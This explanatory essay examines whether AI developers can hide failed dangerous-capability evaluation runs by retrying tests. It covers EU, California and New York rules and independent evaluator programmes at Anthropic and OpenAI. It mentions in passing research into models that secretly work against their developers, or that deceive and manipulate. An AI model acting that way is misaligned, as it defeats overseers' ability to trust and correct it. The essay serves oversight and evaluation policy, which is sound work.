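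Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report describes how they scored each relevant evaluation and drew out the model's abilities, and it includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples can expose a lenient grader or poor prompts, but they come from the reported run, so they can't reveal an earlier run that the company left out. The code also doesn't cap the number of attempts.

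California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

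SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that published a clean seventh run and concealed six earlier alarms might break this rule, although the law doesn't mention repeated evaluations. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to be caught, that is less than a third of the charge needed to deter a single attempt in the example where a pass is worth $100 million and one success is allowed.

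New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record the tests and results used in their assessments in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. This requirement might not have covered discarded runs, since a developer could say it had not used those results. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

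AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such a pledge could matter more for retries than the existing laws do, depending on what the evaluators can see.

### Can independent evaluators see failed runs?

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The researchers can use internal tools roughly comparable to those Anthropic's own risk teams use, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

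With this much access, METR could probably find a failed run if Anthropic kept a record of it. But the published terms don't specifically mention failed runs or require Anthropic to log every attempt.

METR's early reports show that outside reviewers can disagree with a developer's conclusion that its models passed. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

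Readers can't fully check such a judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. With a similar right, an evaluator could report that it had found undisclosed retries without revealing the test.

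OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations with varying access: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review selected tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It can read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
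- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI promises them relevant evaluation results and records of changes to training.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints and see records of the model's behaviour in training and evaluations.
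- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes OpenAI's terms for METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

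Transluce and METR may therefore see some failed runs at OpenAI. But they can't conclude that no others exist, because even a large collection of transcripts may be incomplete. The programme also focuses on how models behave and how well safeguards work, so it may not cover the dangerous-capability evaluations that decide whether a model passes.

Conversations with staff could reveal missing runs. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These conversations would matter less if there were a complete, automatic log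 of evaluations, because evaluators wouldn't have to rely on staff to remember failed runs and mention them.

### Do these rules get in the way of good testing?

A strict cap could force a developer to accept the result of a broken test, which might restrict a safe model. If the grader is at fault, the developer can regrade the saved transcripts. For other faults, it could ask for an exception to the cap. Someone who hasn't seen the score should decide whether the fault is real, because an alarm biases people towards finding faults.

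The reviewer has to be reasonably strict but not perfect, because a few unjustified exceptions would raise the false-pass rate only slightly. If developers persuade the reviewer to void one alarm in ten, the false-pass rate with one success allowed rises from 3.4% to 3.7%. If they persuade the reviewer to void half of the alarms, it rises to 6.5%.

The same problem arises when a company wants to change the rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule when it has good evidence, because otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one. But the standard for relaxing a rule should be much higher when a decision is pending. A sensible compromise would be to apply a looser cutoff only to later models, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the old cutoff was plainly wrong.

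Besides causing false alarms, letting the worst result decide gives the developer a reason to run fewer tests and learn less about the model, because every extra run can only hurt its chance of a pass. Fixing the number of runs in advance removes that incentive for the tests that count, but not for exploratory tests, which are often how evaluators discover a better prompt. A developer that finds clear evidence of danger during exploration still has to act on it, even though it came from outside the registered evaluation.

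Registration is harder when tests become outdated within months. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an assessment in which Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most autonomy tests, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A list of tests approved a year earlier would have been little use.

Developers can register a test as late as the morning they run it, provided they haven't yet seen any results that count. They can also register a survey by recording the questions, the people they will ask and the rule for following up unclear answers. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. An evaluator with access to the original plan could later confirm that the developer had followed it.
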